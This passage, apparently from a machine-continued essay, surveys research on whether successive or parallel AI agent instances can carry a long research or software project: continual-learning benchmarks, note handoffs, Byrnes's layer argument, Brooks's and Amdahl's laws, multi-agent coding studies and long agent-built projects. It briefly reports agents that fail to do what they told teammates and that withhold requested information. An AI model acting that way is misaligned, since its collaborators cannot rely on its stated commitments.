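The example depends on every student being a beginner. An experienced saxophonist can learn a lot from another player's notes on an unfamiliar piece, such as where to breathe, because she already knows how to act on them. A new instance can likewise learn a lot from notes about something its training covered.

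The kind of knowledge in the notes matters. A note on the unstable-training project might contain a fact (run 5 used a newer data file), a procedure (checking for duplicated data whenever the error falls suddenly), or a new concept (a measure of instability that the team invented in June and has since used to define three others).

### Do agents improve with experience?

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do better at a problem after working on related ones. Each of its six tasks is a series of problems that share a hidden structure. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent can query the database up to 15 times per question and scores higher if it uses fewer queries. Halfway through,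 the tables get new names and formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

A strong model might score well on these problems without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each agent in two ways, once keeping its experience from one problem to the next and once starting afresh every time. They then calculated the gain:

gain = (average score with experience − average score without) ÷ (maximum score − average score without)

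An agent that averages 0.40 out of 1 without experience and 0.55 with it has a gain of 25%. A second measure, reward, compares the agent's score with that of GPT-5.4 with no experience. A reward of 0% means that the experienced agent did no better than GPT-5.4 did without any.

The agents kept their experience in different ways. The plain-context agent kept everything that had happened in its context window. The notepad agent revised a set of notes as it worked and received them at the start of each step. The Mem0 software extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE keeps a playbook that it updates after each problem. Claude Code ran as one continuous conversation with compaction.

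| Model | How it kept its experience | Gain | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain context | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 22.3% ± 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 19.0% ± 7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 3.5% ± 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain context | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 20.1% ± 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 15.1% ± 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 4.6% ± 2.7 |
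| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 8.0% ± 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plain context | 6.2% ± 3.8 | −5.6% ± 4.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% ± 3.0 | −0.2% ± 3.4 |

Every agent in the table improved, so models with fixed weights can learn from experience they receive as text. But the best agent achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement. Nobody knows how much more a good learner could achieve, because the tasks have no known best strategy.

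Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats systems built to manage memory. This is true of Sonnet with its notepad, but the evidence for the other models is mixed. Mem0 matched plain context on gain with GPT-5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with the notepad. Sonnet's reward of 3.5% with the notepad also looks worse than it should. Sonnet gained 18.2% but ended up close to a fresh GPT-5.4, so it must have started some way below it. The notepad version was therefore probably weaker even before it had any experience to record.

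Plain context was possible only because the series were fairly short. In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk about the benchmark, Asawa (2026) said that the tasks may not have pushed plain context to its limits. The notepad results matter more for a project that lasts for months.

How much the agents improved also seems to depend on what they had to learn. With plain context, Sonnet improved steadily at mapping all the transmitters in a frequency band across 90 radio scans. Transmitters often went silent for long periods, so the agent mostly had to remember where it had seen them before. It also learned quickly to forecast sales. It gained very little at poker, at working in an unfamiliar codebase, or at interpreting a series of disease studies. The disease studies shared a structure that experts had judged learnable, but none of the agents found it. Asawa and colleagues think chance correlations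 misled them. One of the clearest successes was therefore a task that relied on remembering facts, while the clearest failure required the agents to work out something general from confusing examples. The codebase result doesn't fit this pattern well, since a codebase's layout is also a matter of fact.

Notes did have one advantage when conditions changed. Asawa and colleagues looked separately at the first problem after each change, such as the move to new table names. Sonnet with its notepad was the best of the agents at carrying useful knowledge across these changes, though it was slower than plain context to pick up what was new. This advantage could matter more in a long project, where conditions change many times, than it did in the overall scores.

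An agent can also have the right information and not use it. In one disease study from Asawa's talk, an agent with a notepad wrongly dismissed some definitions as coming "from a different study schema that doesn't apply here". Another agent lowered its sales forecast because it thought the number was too high, decided the new one was too low, and went back to the first instead of trying something in between. *MemoryBench* (2025), a test of whether memory systems learn from simulated users' feedback, also reports that existing systems use that feedback poorly.

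### Notes from one research task to the next

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran experiments closer to AI research in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. They gave five agents series of three to five related machine-learning tasks, such as building forecasts from several sets of energy data, usually with 30 minutes for each task. The agent wrote code, ran experiments and chose a final solution. Qin and colleagues compared agents that kept their session and files throughout the series with fresh instances that started each task with nothing.

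A quarter of the way through the time limit, the experienced agents were ahead by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale, but by the end their lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. With experience, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose substantially better final solutions (by 7.6 points), while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose slightly worse ones.

The early lead came mainly from getting a first working solution sooner, which saved Sonnet and Kimi K3 about nine minutes per task, a large part of a 30-minute session. After that, the experienced agents were no better than fresh ones at improving their solutions. On these tasks, experience therefore affects how long replacement takes more than how good the results are.

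Those agents kept everything, but for the energy series Qin and colleagues also tried a setup much closer to a chain of instances with shared documentation. Every task went to a fresh instance, which received only "insight cards" written by earlier ones. Each card contained a claim about what works, the evidence, the writer's confidence, when the claim applies, what to do about it, and when it fails. To test whether the content mattered, they gave other instances cards from an unrelated series.

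Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol had better first solutions with relevant cards than with unrelated ones, by 2.6 to 5.9 points. But all three did worse on a measure that combines how good their solutions were with how early they found them. Sonnet's first solution was slightly worse with relevant cards, but it did much better on the combined measure. Final results changed little for Sonnet, Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, and were worse for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, very specific cards kept Sonnet working on a weaker type of forecasting model.

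This result is discouraging for handoffs, since the cards had most of what a good note should contain. But the experiment was a single short series, and Qin and colleagues ran most of their comparisons only once. The tasks also used standard methods. The models already knew how to build a forecast, so they could use a card mostly as a reminder of a procedure or a guide to which one to try first. Qin and colleagues make a similar point about the strongest models, which did so well from a fresh start that experience had less to add. The experiment therefore can't show how useful notes would be for something the models had never come across.

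### The linear algebra experiment

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects notes to fail when the ideas in them are missing from the model's training data. In a 2026 online discussion, he described a thought experiment about linear algebra, the mathematics of grids of numbers called matrices. A developer removes linear algebra, and everything that builds on it, from the training data and trains a model on the rest. Someone then puts several linear algebra textbooks into the model's context window and asks difficult questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail, however long it reasons.

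His argument depends on how a model produces text. For each new token, it runs a calculation through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer builds on the results of the layers below. The top layer's result determines the token, and the calculation starts again from the bottom for the next one. A layer can use what lower layers worked out about earlier tokens, but it can't use what higher layers worked out. From there the argument goes:

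1. The concepts in the textbooks depend on one another. An eigenvector, for example, is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, so nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding what a matrix does.
2. The model has to form these concepts in order, and each one uses up some of its layers.
3. The number of layers is fixed, so the model runs out of them before it gets to the more advanced concepts.
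4. It can't build on its progress, because its weights stay the same and it begins again at the bottom layer with every token.
5. Its own notes don't help, because they are just more text about concepts it doesn't have.

A person with the same textbooks could learn the subject in weeks or months, because reading changes her brain. Byrnes thinks her notes contribute little to this. If she could send them back to herself on the first day, they wouldn't save her much work, because she would still have to learn all the concepts. For the same reason, he doubts that a model would do any better with the notes of Arthur Cayley, who helped invent the subject.

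### Can writing make up for the missing layers?

A commenter named Alex agreed that the models of the time would fail, but thought later ones might succeed even if their weights stayed fixed during use.

Alex first objects to step 4. When a model writes a word, it turns the top layer's result into text, which then goes back in at the bottom. A model that reasons for a thousand words therefore goes through its layers at least a thousand times, and each pass can build on the last. Similarly, someone doing long multiplication can write down the partial results and then add them up without working them out again.

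The next objection is that the model keeps the results from each layer for every token in its context window, and can use them when it processes later tokens. Suppose the model writes a good explanation of a matrix. If its lower layers can turn that explanation into a usable idea of a matrix, the model can start from this idea at every later token, much as if the idea had been in the weights.

Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations. The model's own explanation is like another textbook page, which the model has to understand from scratch each time. Another participant pointed out that each word the model writes keeps only a small part of the top layer's result, which is a long list of numbers.

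The disagreement is about whether any text could give the lower layers a new concept quickly enough to leave room to build on it. Alex thought developers could train models to write such text by rewarding explanations that work. A model might learn to write analogies that suit it, explain the same idea in several ways, and look for another passage when it notices it hasn't understood.

Both sides accept the facts about layers. Byrnes also accepts that a model could in principle carry out any calculation by writing out the steps, though he thinks it would be following rules without understanding them, and that nobody could do real mathematics this way. The rest is conjecture, because nobody has shown that linear algebra needs more layers than today's models have, or that training produces the kind of explanation Alex has in mind. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run his experiment. Alex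 later still thought that such explanations might exist for a model in the near future, but was a little less confident.

Step 5 looks like the weakest part of the argument, because a note can often explain a new idea in terms of old ones. For example, multiplying two matrices is a series of ordinary multiplications and additions, so a model that knows arithmetic could follow a recipe for it, then work through examples and record what tends to happen. Byrnes could reply that following a recipe isn't the same as recognizing when a matrix would help with a new problem. That second skill is close to what Naur thought documents couldn't pass on, and it is the one research needs most.

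The closest real test of whether a model can learn from notes came in 2024, when Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book and other material on Kalamang, a language fewer than 200 people speak. Google reported that the model learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that almost all the benefit models get from a grammar book like this one comes from its example translations rather than its explanations of the grammar.

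A frozen model can therefore learn many new facts from a book and use them immediately. The Kalamang result is much weaker evidence that it can learn new concepts from explanations. Kalamang also requires fewer new concepts than linear algebra, which is the difference that matters to Byrnes. A model that knows other languages already understands what a verb or a suffix is.

### How many new concepts does research need?

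Alex also argued that automating AI research may not require models to learn new ideas as deep as linear algebra. AI research draws on statistics, machine learning and other fields that already have well-developed concepts. Models learn these concepts in training, and there are still plenty of improvements to find with them.

This is probably right about much of the work. The project on unstable training might need a new measure of instability, but the team would define it using things the model already knows, such as the error and the size of the weights. An instance that reads the definition has to take only one step beyond what it knows. It would get harder if the team defined more measures in terms of the first, and then built a theory on those. After a year, a new instance might face something more like Byrnes's textbook, though much shorter.

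Byrnes says models do worst in unusual private codebases, where many parts depend on one another in ways that appear nowhere on the internet, and he attributes this to the same limit. If he is right, a team could run into the limit on an ordinary project, without trying to invent any new theory. Sonnet's small gain in the unfamiliar codebase is consistent with this, but the gain may have been small simply because Sonnet chose poorly what to remember.

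### Training models to write and use notes

In almost all the experiments so far, the models wrote notes because someone told them to, and nobody had trained them on how much the notes helped the reader. *Prosaic Continual Learning* only sketches a way to train them like this.

A 2025 system called MemAgent does something similar on a smaller scale. It reads a long text in sections and rewrites a short set of notes after each one. For the next section it has only the question, the notes and the new text, so each step is a handoff to a reader that remembers nothing else. If the final answer is correct, training rewards all the steps that led to it, including the note-writing. The developers trained it on texts of about 32,000 tokens with a context window of 8,000, and reported that its performance fell by less than 5% on texts of 3.5 million tokens.

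This suggests that rewarding useful notes works, and that the habit carries over to chains much longer than those in training. Such training might reduce the losses from repeated rewriting, which badly damaged GPT-5.4's notes. But MemAgent is given the question at the start, so it can tell which facts to keep. An instance on a research project has to write notes for questions that nobody has asked yet. A developer would also have to wait much longer to find out whether research notes had helped, and then work out which of several hundred were responsible.

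Patel would rather train the experience into the weights. In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he describes a method called on-policy self-distillation. The developer takes a model with a long session in its context window and trains a copy without that context to make the same predictions. If this works, the copy behaves as though it had been through the session, and nobody has to put the lessons into words.

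One project still produces very little training data. Patel's example of a product that already learns from its users is the autocomplete in the programming tool Cursor, which learns one narrow skill from over 400 million requests a day. A model retains a small amount of information much better in its context window than in its weights. Patel calculates that the open model Llama 3 70B stores about 35 million times as much data per token in its context window as its weights hold per token of training text.

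A laboratory could combine notes with periodic training. The notes would hold the project's facts and procedures. A frozen model can use facts well if it can find them. Written procedures seem to give a new instance a faster start, but they can also tie it to the wrong approach. Every few months, the laboratory could train the project's new concepts into the weights, using worked examples and practice problems that the instances had written. This would be continual learning in the narrow sense, so Patel would be right that notes alone aren't enough. But the instances would have to learn from notes only the concepts that the project had developed since the last round of training.

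## What does it cost to coordinate many instances?

Instances that work one at a time need good notes and perhaps some retraining, but nobody has to coordinate them. Working this way may be slow, so a laboratory that wants its answer sooner can put a hundred instances on the project at once. Those instances then have to divide the work, avoid undoing each other's changes, and combine their results.

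### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks ran the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he wrote that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", which programmers now call Brooks's law. Brooks admitted that this oversimplifies, but he thought it was true mainly because newcomers need training and a larger team has to communicate more.

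Suppose four programmers have three weeks of work left, and their manager adds four more people. The newcomers need three weeks to learn the project, and teaching them takes up half of the original team's time. After three weeks, half the work is left, and the eight of them need most of another week to finish it.

Training newcomers is a much smaller problem for AI instances than for human researchers, because an instance can read the notes quickly without taking up a colleague's time. However, every new session has to read them again.

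Communication is harder to avoid. If any two workers in a team of n might need to talk, the number of pairs is:

n(n − 1) ÷ 2

A team of 10 workers has 45 possible pairs and a team of 100 has 4,950, so a team ten times as large has 110 times as many pairs. This is an upper limit on how many pairs need to communicate, since most pairs in a large team never do. The actual number depends on how much each part of the work affects the others.

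A hierarchy needs far fewer lines of communication. If each member except the leader reports to one other member, a team of 100 has 99 reporting lines. It might have a leader, nine coordinators, and ten workers under each coordinator. But a worker's finding then has to pass through two coordinators and the leader to reach a worker in a different group, and each of them may leave something out. If each passes on 90% of what it receives, about 73% of the finding arrives.

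### Work that has to happen in order

Workers who never needed to talk would still run into another limit. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same is true of a project. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in order, and n workers split the rest equally, then at best:

speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

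Suppose a project would take one worker 100 days, and 20 of those days are work that has to happen in order. A hundred workers can do the other 80 days of work in 0.8 days, so the project takes 20.8 days, which is 4.8 times faster. Ten workers would already make it 3.6 times faster, and no number of workers could make it more than five times faster. If only 5% of the work had to happen in order, 100 workers could finish about 17 times faster.

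Some parts of a research project are easy to divide among instances. On the unstable-training project, several instances could each test a different explanation while others checked the data for duplicates or read the literature. But nobody could have known to repeat run 5 with the old data file until run 5 had stayed stable. The team also has to prepare the data before training a model, and train the model before evaluating it. Adding instances doesn't make a three-day training run finish sooner.

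A laboratory can save some of this time by starting follow-up experiments before it knows which ones it will need. If it has two options for the starting weights and two for the data file, it can start all four runs on the same day. With ten such decisions, each with two options, there would be 1,024 combinations. The laboratory would soon run out of computing time for experiments, and adding instances wouldn't provide more of it.

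Amdahl's formula holds each worker's speed fixed. An instance that reads and writes code ten times faster than a person would also shorten the steps that must be done in order, except for time spent waiting. So a single fast instance might save more time on some projects than a large team would. The formula also leaves out the overhead of dividing and coordinating the work, which makes the real speedup smaller.

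### When does a team do better than one agent?

The broadest comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six kinds of task. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

- separate workers, whose answers the software simply joined together
- workers who discussed the task with each other
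- workers under a coordinator
- workers under a coordinator who could also talk to each other

The members of a team shared a total budget equal to a single agent's, an average of about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. The table shows how the teams' success rates differed from a single agent's on three of the tasks.

| Task | One agent's success rate | Separate workers | Discussion | Coordinator | Coordinator and discussion |
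|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +75% | +81% | +73% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | 56.8% | −70% | −42% | −50% | −39% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −15% | −5% | −3% | −2% |

The financial work divided naturally into separate tasks. In one example, a worker read the news about a merger, another read the company's filings, and a third assessed the effect on its operations. The coordinator combined their findings. A single agent had to do all of this in turn and did none of it thoroughly enough.

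In the planning game, each step depends on the one before. One agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting it. A team assigned one worker to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs were unnecessary, because looking up a recipe is instant and every worker can see the inventory, but the team used much of its budget on messages about them.

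The small losses on SWE-bench fit what Kim and colleagues consider their firmest result. Once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding more agents tended to lower performance, because there was less to gain and the overhead was the same. But they used only 20 SWE-bench tasks, so losses of 2 to 5% could easily be due to chance.

Matching the token budgets makes this a fair test of how much each setup achieves per token. It is less useful for judging what a laboratory could achieve if it gave every instance a full budget. The budget was also only 4,800 tokens, or about seven pages of text, so a few messages use up a large share of it. The same messages would hardly matter in a task that took a million tokens, though a longer task would probably need more of them.

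### When each agent has part of the information

Instances that research in parallel learn different things, and someone has to combine what they learn. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this step by splitting the data for a problem equally among 2 to 100 agents, which could communicate freely for a limited number of rounds. The easiest problems, such as finding the largest number, only require collecting a result from each agent. The middle level includes running totals, where each agent mostly needs its neighbour's result. In the hardest problems, such as sorting a list, any agent may need data from any other.

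For comparison, a single agent received all the data. These are the results for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with the single agent's score in brackets:

| Level | 2 agents | 10 agents | 50 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 82% (97%) | 51% (77%) | 18% (33%) |
| Middle | 62% (90%) | 22% (73%) | 6% (30%) |
| Hardest | 41% (80%) | 9% (60%) | 0% (27%) |

Pairs scored 15% to 49% lower than the single agent, and groups of 50 scored 80% and 100% lower on the two harder levels. The single agent's scores also fell, because Liu and colleagues gave larger teams more data in total.

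The agents often had enough information and still got the answer wrong. On the easiest problems, 88% of the agents running DeepSeek-V3.1, another open model, came close to the right answer, but only 62% got it exactly. In the runs Liu and colleagues examined, the most common failure was answering too soon. One agent in a team of 100 answered after contacting only 28 of the others. In other runs, the agents couldn't agree, or had all the data but miscalculated.

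Nobody would use 50 language models to sort a list, since a line of code can do it. The experiment matters because research has a similar problem that no line of code can solve. Ten instances may each have one piece of evidence when the right conclusion depends on all ten. But the comparison favours the single agent, because everything fit into its context window. A laboratory would mainly split up information that was too long for one window, so a single agent couldn't take it all in at once.

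### Is there a best team size?

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested Brooks's idea by having teams of 1 to 32 agents, all running Kimi K2, build eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. The tokens used per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose as it grew further. Total token use rose throughout.

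This part of the study doesn't show that eight is the best team size, because it didn't measure the quality of the applications or how long they took to build. An agent may use fewer tokens because it is working efficiently or because it has less to do. The rise beyond eight is easier to interpret. If the work were simply spread more thinly, each agent should have needed fewer tokens, so something about the larger team was creating extra work.

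Other studies also find a peak, but at different team sizes. In a smaller test by Kim and colleagues with teams of up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped improving at a smaller team size. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested up to eight copies of an older model discussing exam questions. On abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. Filler text made the conversations equally long for every team, so length alone didn't cause the fall. The exact peak is unreliable, though, because there were only 17 algebra questions.

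The best number of instances probably depends more on the task than on any general law. A hundred instances can each check a different data file with almost no coordination, but three may already be too many if they are all writing the same function.

### Changes that work alone and fail together

On a software project, agents working in parallel usually each have their own copy of the code and merge their changes at the end. Version control software detects when two changes affect the same line, but not when changes to different lines are incompatible.

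*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a shop that keeps its prices in a database. One agent speeds up the program by saving a copy of each price after someone looks it up, and it changes the existing update function to discard the copy when the price changes. A second agent, unaware of the saved copies, writes a new function that updates many prices at once but doesn't discard them. Both changes work alone, and they merge without conflict. But when the new function lowers a price from 100 to 80, the shop keeps charging 100 because it still uses the saved copy.

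The same thing could happen in research. Suppose one instance changes how an evaluation averages its scores, and another then compares a new model with last week's figures. The code runs and the numbers look plausible, but the new model seems better only because the scoring changed.

Pugachev (2025), in *CodeCRDT*, eliminated merge failures by having up to five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents edit the same document at once, as people do in an online word processor. Agents claimed tasks by putting their names against them. In 600 runs on six small web programs, half with agents working in parallel and half in sequence, the software never failed to combine the edits. But the combined code sometimes defined the same thing twice, or had one part that passed on data in a form another part couldn't use. After checking 60 runs by hand, Pugachev puts the rate of these conflicts at 5 to 10%. He also gives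 rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which can't both be right if the overall figure is, so the paper shows only that such conflicts occurred, not how often.

Working in parallel didn't always save time. It was 21% faster for a game of noughts and crosses, whose parts were mostly independent, but 39% slower for a program that animates algorithms, whose parts depended more on each other. Some of the slowdown came from the parallel agents writing much more code, so coordination doesn't account for all of it.

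To test how often such conflicts occur in ordinary work, Xia and his co-authors had agents redo 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a widely used web framework. In 834 runs, only one pair of changes worked separately and failed together. They then constructed tasks in which one change altered a piece of Django that the other relied on, and GPT-5.5's code failed in 105 of 108 runs. The real rate for a busy team of agents is probably between these two, because the constructed tasks were designed to cause conflicts, while the real changes had already been through human review, which tends to remove them. The sample of real changes also excluded pairs that edited the same lines in incompatible ways.

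*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same open-source project and let them talk to each other while they worked. In its 652 tasks, the two features were compatible but usually affected the same code. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent assigned both features.

Messages between agents reduced merge conflicts but didn't raise the success rate. Many messages were vague or arrived too late to help. Agents also didn't always do what they had said they would, or overwrote each other's work on the assumption that it would merge cleanly. Khatua and colleagues contrast this with human teams, but they didn't test any. Their test was also strict, because the merge happened after both agents had finished and neither could repair the result. A laboratory would normally let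 an agent see the failed tests and try again.

### Can better organisation reduce these costs?

One way to reduce communication is to divide the work into modules, parts that seldom affect one another. In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas argued that each module should hide its inner workings, so that other programmers need to know only how to use it. Brooks at first thought everyone should see everything, but twenty years after his book came out he wrote that Parnas had been right.

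*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) proposes a planner that gives each AI agent a separate part of the code before work starts and works out the order in which to merge their changes. The reasoning is that a warning about overlapping work can help people, who take hours over a change, but may come too late for an agent that takes seconds. The studies above offer some indirect support for dividing work into modules, since the teams did best at financial analysis and the parallel coders were fastest on the game, and both tasks divided easily. But neither study compared good and bad divisions of the same task. Separate files also wouldn't have prevented the shop's pricing mistake. Research modules are harder to keep fixed, because a later result can show that the team divided up the wrong question.

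The evidence on hierarchy is more direct, but mixed. On average across Kim and colleagues' six tests, one agent succeeded 46.6% of the time, workers with a coordinator 46.3%, and workers who discussed the task 47.7%. A coordinator did help catch some mistakes. Agents overlooked something the team had already established in 8% of cases with a coordinator, compared with 24% when they worked separately.

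Wu and colleagues also built a team with a coordinator, following Brooks's suggestion that a software team should work like a surgical team, with specialists supporting one person in charge. On five web applications, the team completed 85.7% of the required functions and Claude Code completed 82.0%, but five applications are too few to establish that the team was better. The two used almost the same number of tokens, but the team took about a third longer, mostly because of one slow task.

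Liu and colleagues found that, on their hardest problems, teams did worse when one agent became the leader and collected everyone's data, because that agent had too much to process. None of these three studies tested a hierarchy with several levels, such as the team of 100 with its 99 reporting lines. The extra levels should spare the leader some of this work, but information can also be lost at each one.

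A shared record could replace many of the messages, since an instance can look up a finding without waiting for a colleague to reply. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) provides some evidence that this would help. In its experiment, ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and were told to complete as many tasks as possible as a group. Each task needed several pieces, a public list showed who had which, and there was no penalty for sending one. But OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as a perfect team would have, partly because its copies often didn't send what others asked for. When software answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95%. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 65% to 80%, but two of the weaker models still did badly.

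The agents in that experiment knew which pieces they needed. Liu and colleagues' agents had to work out more for themselves, and shared files helped them less. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 32% with shared files, 39% with direct messages and 40% when every message went to the whole team. Liu and colleagues say shared files did worst in most cases, but their figures show this only for DeepSeek. For the other two models, shared files came second, behind direct messages.

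If everyone reads all of a shared record, the work still grows in the way that worried Brooks, because a team ten times as large does a hundred times as much reading in total. To avoid this, the team needs an index or somebody to decide who has to know what, and that brings back some of the coordination.

Automatic tests can find conflicts that nobody foresaw. If the shop has a test that changes a price in bulk and then looks it up, the test will catch the mistake as soon as the two changes are combined. Xia and his co-authors used tests to detect their failures, and large builds by teams of agents, such as the C compiler in the next section, rely heavily on them. But none of the studies here measured how much of the loss a team could recover by running the combined tests and fixing what failed. Measuring this seems the most useful next experiment, because most programmers already work this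 way.

Tests would help less with the changed evaluation, because no program can check every conclusion that depends on an old score. The laboratory's software could label each score with the version of the evaluation that produced it and block comparisons between versions, but someone would have to anticipate the need for that rule or discover it after a mistake.

### Do stronger models lose less?

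None of these studies ran the same test on 2025 models and their 2026 successors, so they don't show a trend. Most of the evidence comes from 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A stronger model should make fewer calculation errors and might send clearer messages, so some of the losses will probably shrink.

However, stronger models weren't reliably better at cooperating across the eight models that Yadav and colleagues tested, and o3-mini completed three times as many tasks as the more capable o3. Explicit instructions about when to ask, send and submit roughly doubled the performance of models that had struggled to carry out the task. A small reward for sharing helped models that had withheld information. *Compositional RL* (2026), which studied methods of combining models, similarly reports that benchmark scores didn't predict how well the more capable general-purpose models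 worked with others.

GPT-5.5 failed in 105 of 108 runs, the clearest result for a 2026 model. A smarter model wouldn't have done much better, because it would have had no way of seeing the other change. When Xia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a short, accurate description of that change, it succeeded in 89 of the 108 runs. But they wrote the description from a template after the other change was complete. Agents working at the same time would have to describe unfinished code, and the GPT-5 and Claude agents in CooperBench did that badly.

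Stronger models may also make teams less necessary. If adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about half the time, more tasks will pass that point as models improve. This would make it easier to replace a researcher with instances working one after another, but it wouldn't much help a laboratory that wanted to finish her six-month project in a week by running a hundred at once.

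## What have teams of fresh agents achieved on long projects?

Most of the team experiments so far lasted minutes or hours. Since the start of 2026, a few developers have kept teams of agents on one software project for a week or more, with new instances taking over from old ones throughout. These projects are the closest anyone has come to testing the reply to Patel. Similar research projects are rarer and have had mixed results.

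### A C compiler

In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic ran one of the first long projects done by a team of fresh agents. He had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that they went through nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, at a total cost of just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. If all 16 agents ran continuously, the average session lasted less than three hours.

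Every session started with an empty context window and the same general instructions. To claim a task, an agent put a file with the task's name in a shared folder and removed it when the work was done. The agents kept progress files up to date, and an agent stuck on a bug often listed the approaches that had failed. The agents had no coordinator and no other way to communicate.

The agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that passed 99% of the tests in most standard test suites. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three kinds of processor.

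The agents got stuck when they tried to compile the kernel. Until then there had been many separate failures, so each agent could fix a different one. Compiling the kernel was a single large task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes, so having 16 of them didn't help.

Carlini solved this by devising a new test. It used GCC, a long-established C compiler, to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler to compile the rest. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it didn't, the test could narrow down which file was responsible. This let the agents look for different bugs in different places. The test worked only because a good C compiler already existed.

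Towards the end, new features and bug fixes often broke working features. Carlini tried hard to fix the compiler's remaining faults, with limited success. For example, one piece of code for starting Linux on PCs has to fit into 32 kilobytes, but the compiler's version took up more than 60, so Claude used GCC to compile it instead.

Missing context may explain some of this, because an instance that has only read the progress files may not know what else depends on the code it is changing. Group B had roughly the same trouble with Naur's compiler. But the model's ability mattered too. Carlini had given the same project to earlier Claude models, including Opus 4.5, which could write a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. His account doesn't show how much each cause contributed, because every agent on the project was equally new to it.

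Carlini specified parts of the design himself, watched for mistakes, and wrote tests to catch them. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner thought that AI is automating implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important.

### Cursor's larger teams

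The programming-tool company Cursor has run hundreds of agents at once. They spent almost a week building a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files, according to a copy of the company's post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. In a blog post of the same name, Willison (2026) quotes Cursor as saying it used trillions of tokens on a single project. That is roughly a thousand times as many as the C compiler took.

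At first, Cursor let the agents coordinate themselves through shared files. This caused bottlenecks and made the agents avoid risky work, according to Plushcap's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a summary of the post. Cursor then gave the agents fixed roles. Planners divided up the project, workers did the tasks without having to think about the whole, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished.

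Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a summary of a later post, adds that Cursor had tried a single agent on the browser, but the task overwhelmed it. The controlled studies of teams mostly used tasks that one agent could manage alone, so they may underestimate how much a team helps on a project this big.

Cursor's post also claims that after the code had grown to a million lines, new agents could still understand it and make useful progress. If so, that is good evidence that fresh instances can take over a large project. But this is the company's own assessment, and lines of code are a poor measure of progress. In comments reposted in Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), Willison describes a browser that displayed Google's homepage mostly correctly, but with badly styled buttons and a huge plus icon near one of them.

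Cursor's longest reported run took more than three weeks. The agents moved part of the company's own product from one web framework to another, adding 266,000 lines of code and deleting 193,000. They could refer to the old version to see what the new one should do.

### The Bun port

Bun is a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner began writing it in 2021 in the programming language Zig. By 2026 he wanted to move it to Rust, a language that prevents many of the memory errors that kept making Bun crash. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days, for about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so he is describing his employer's model.

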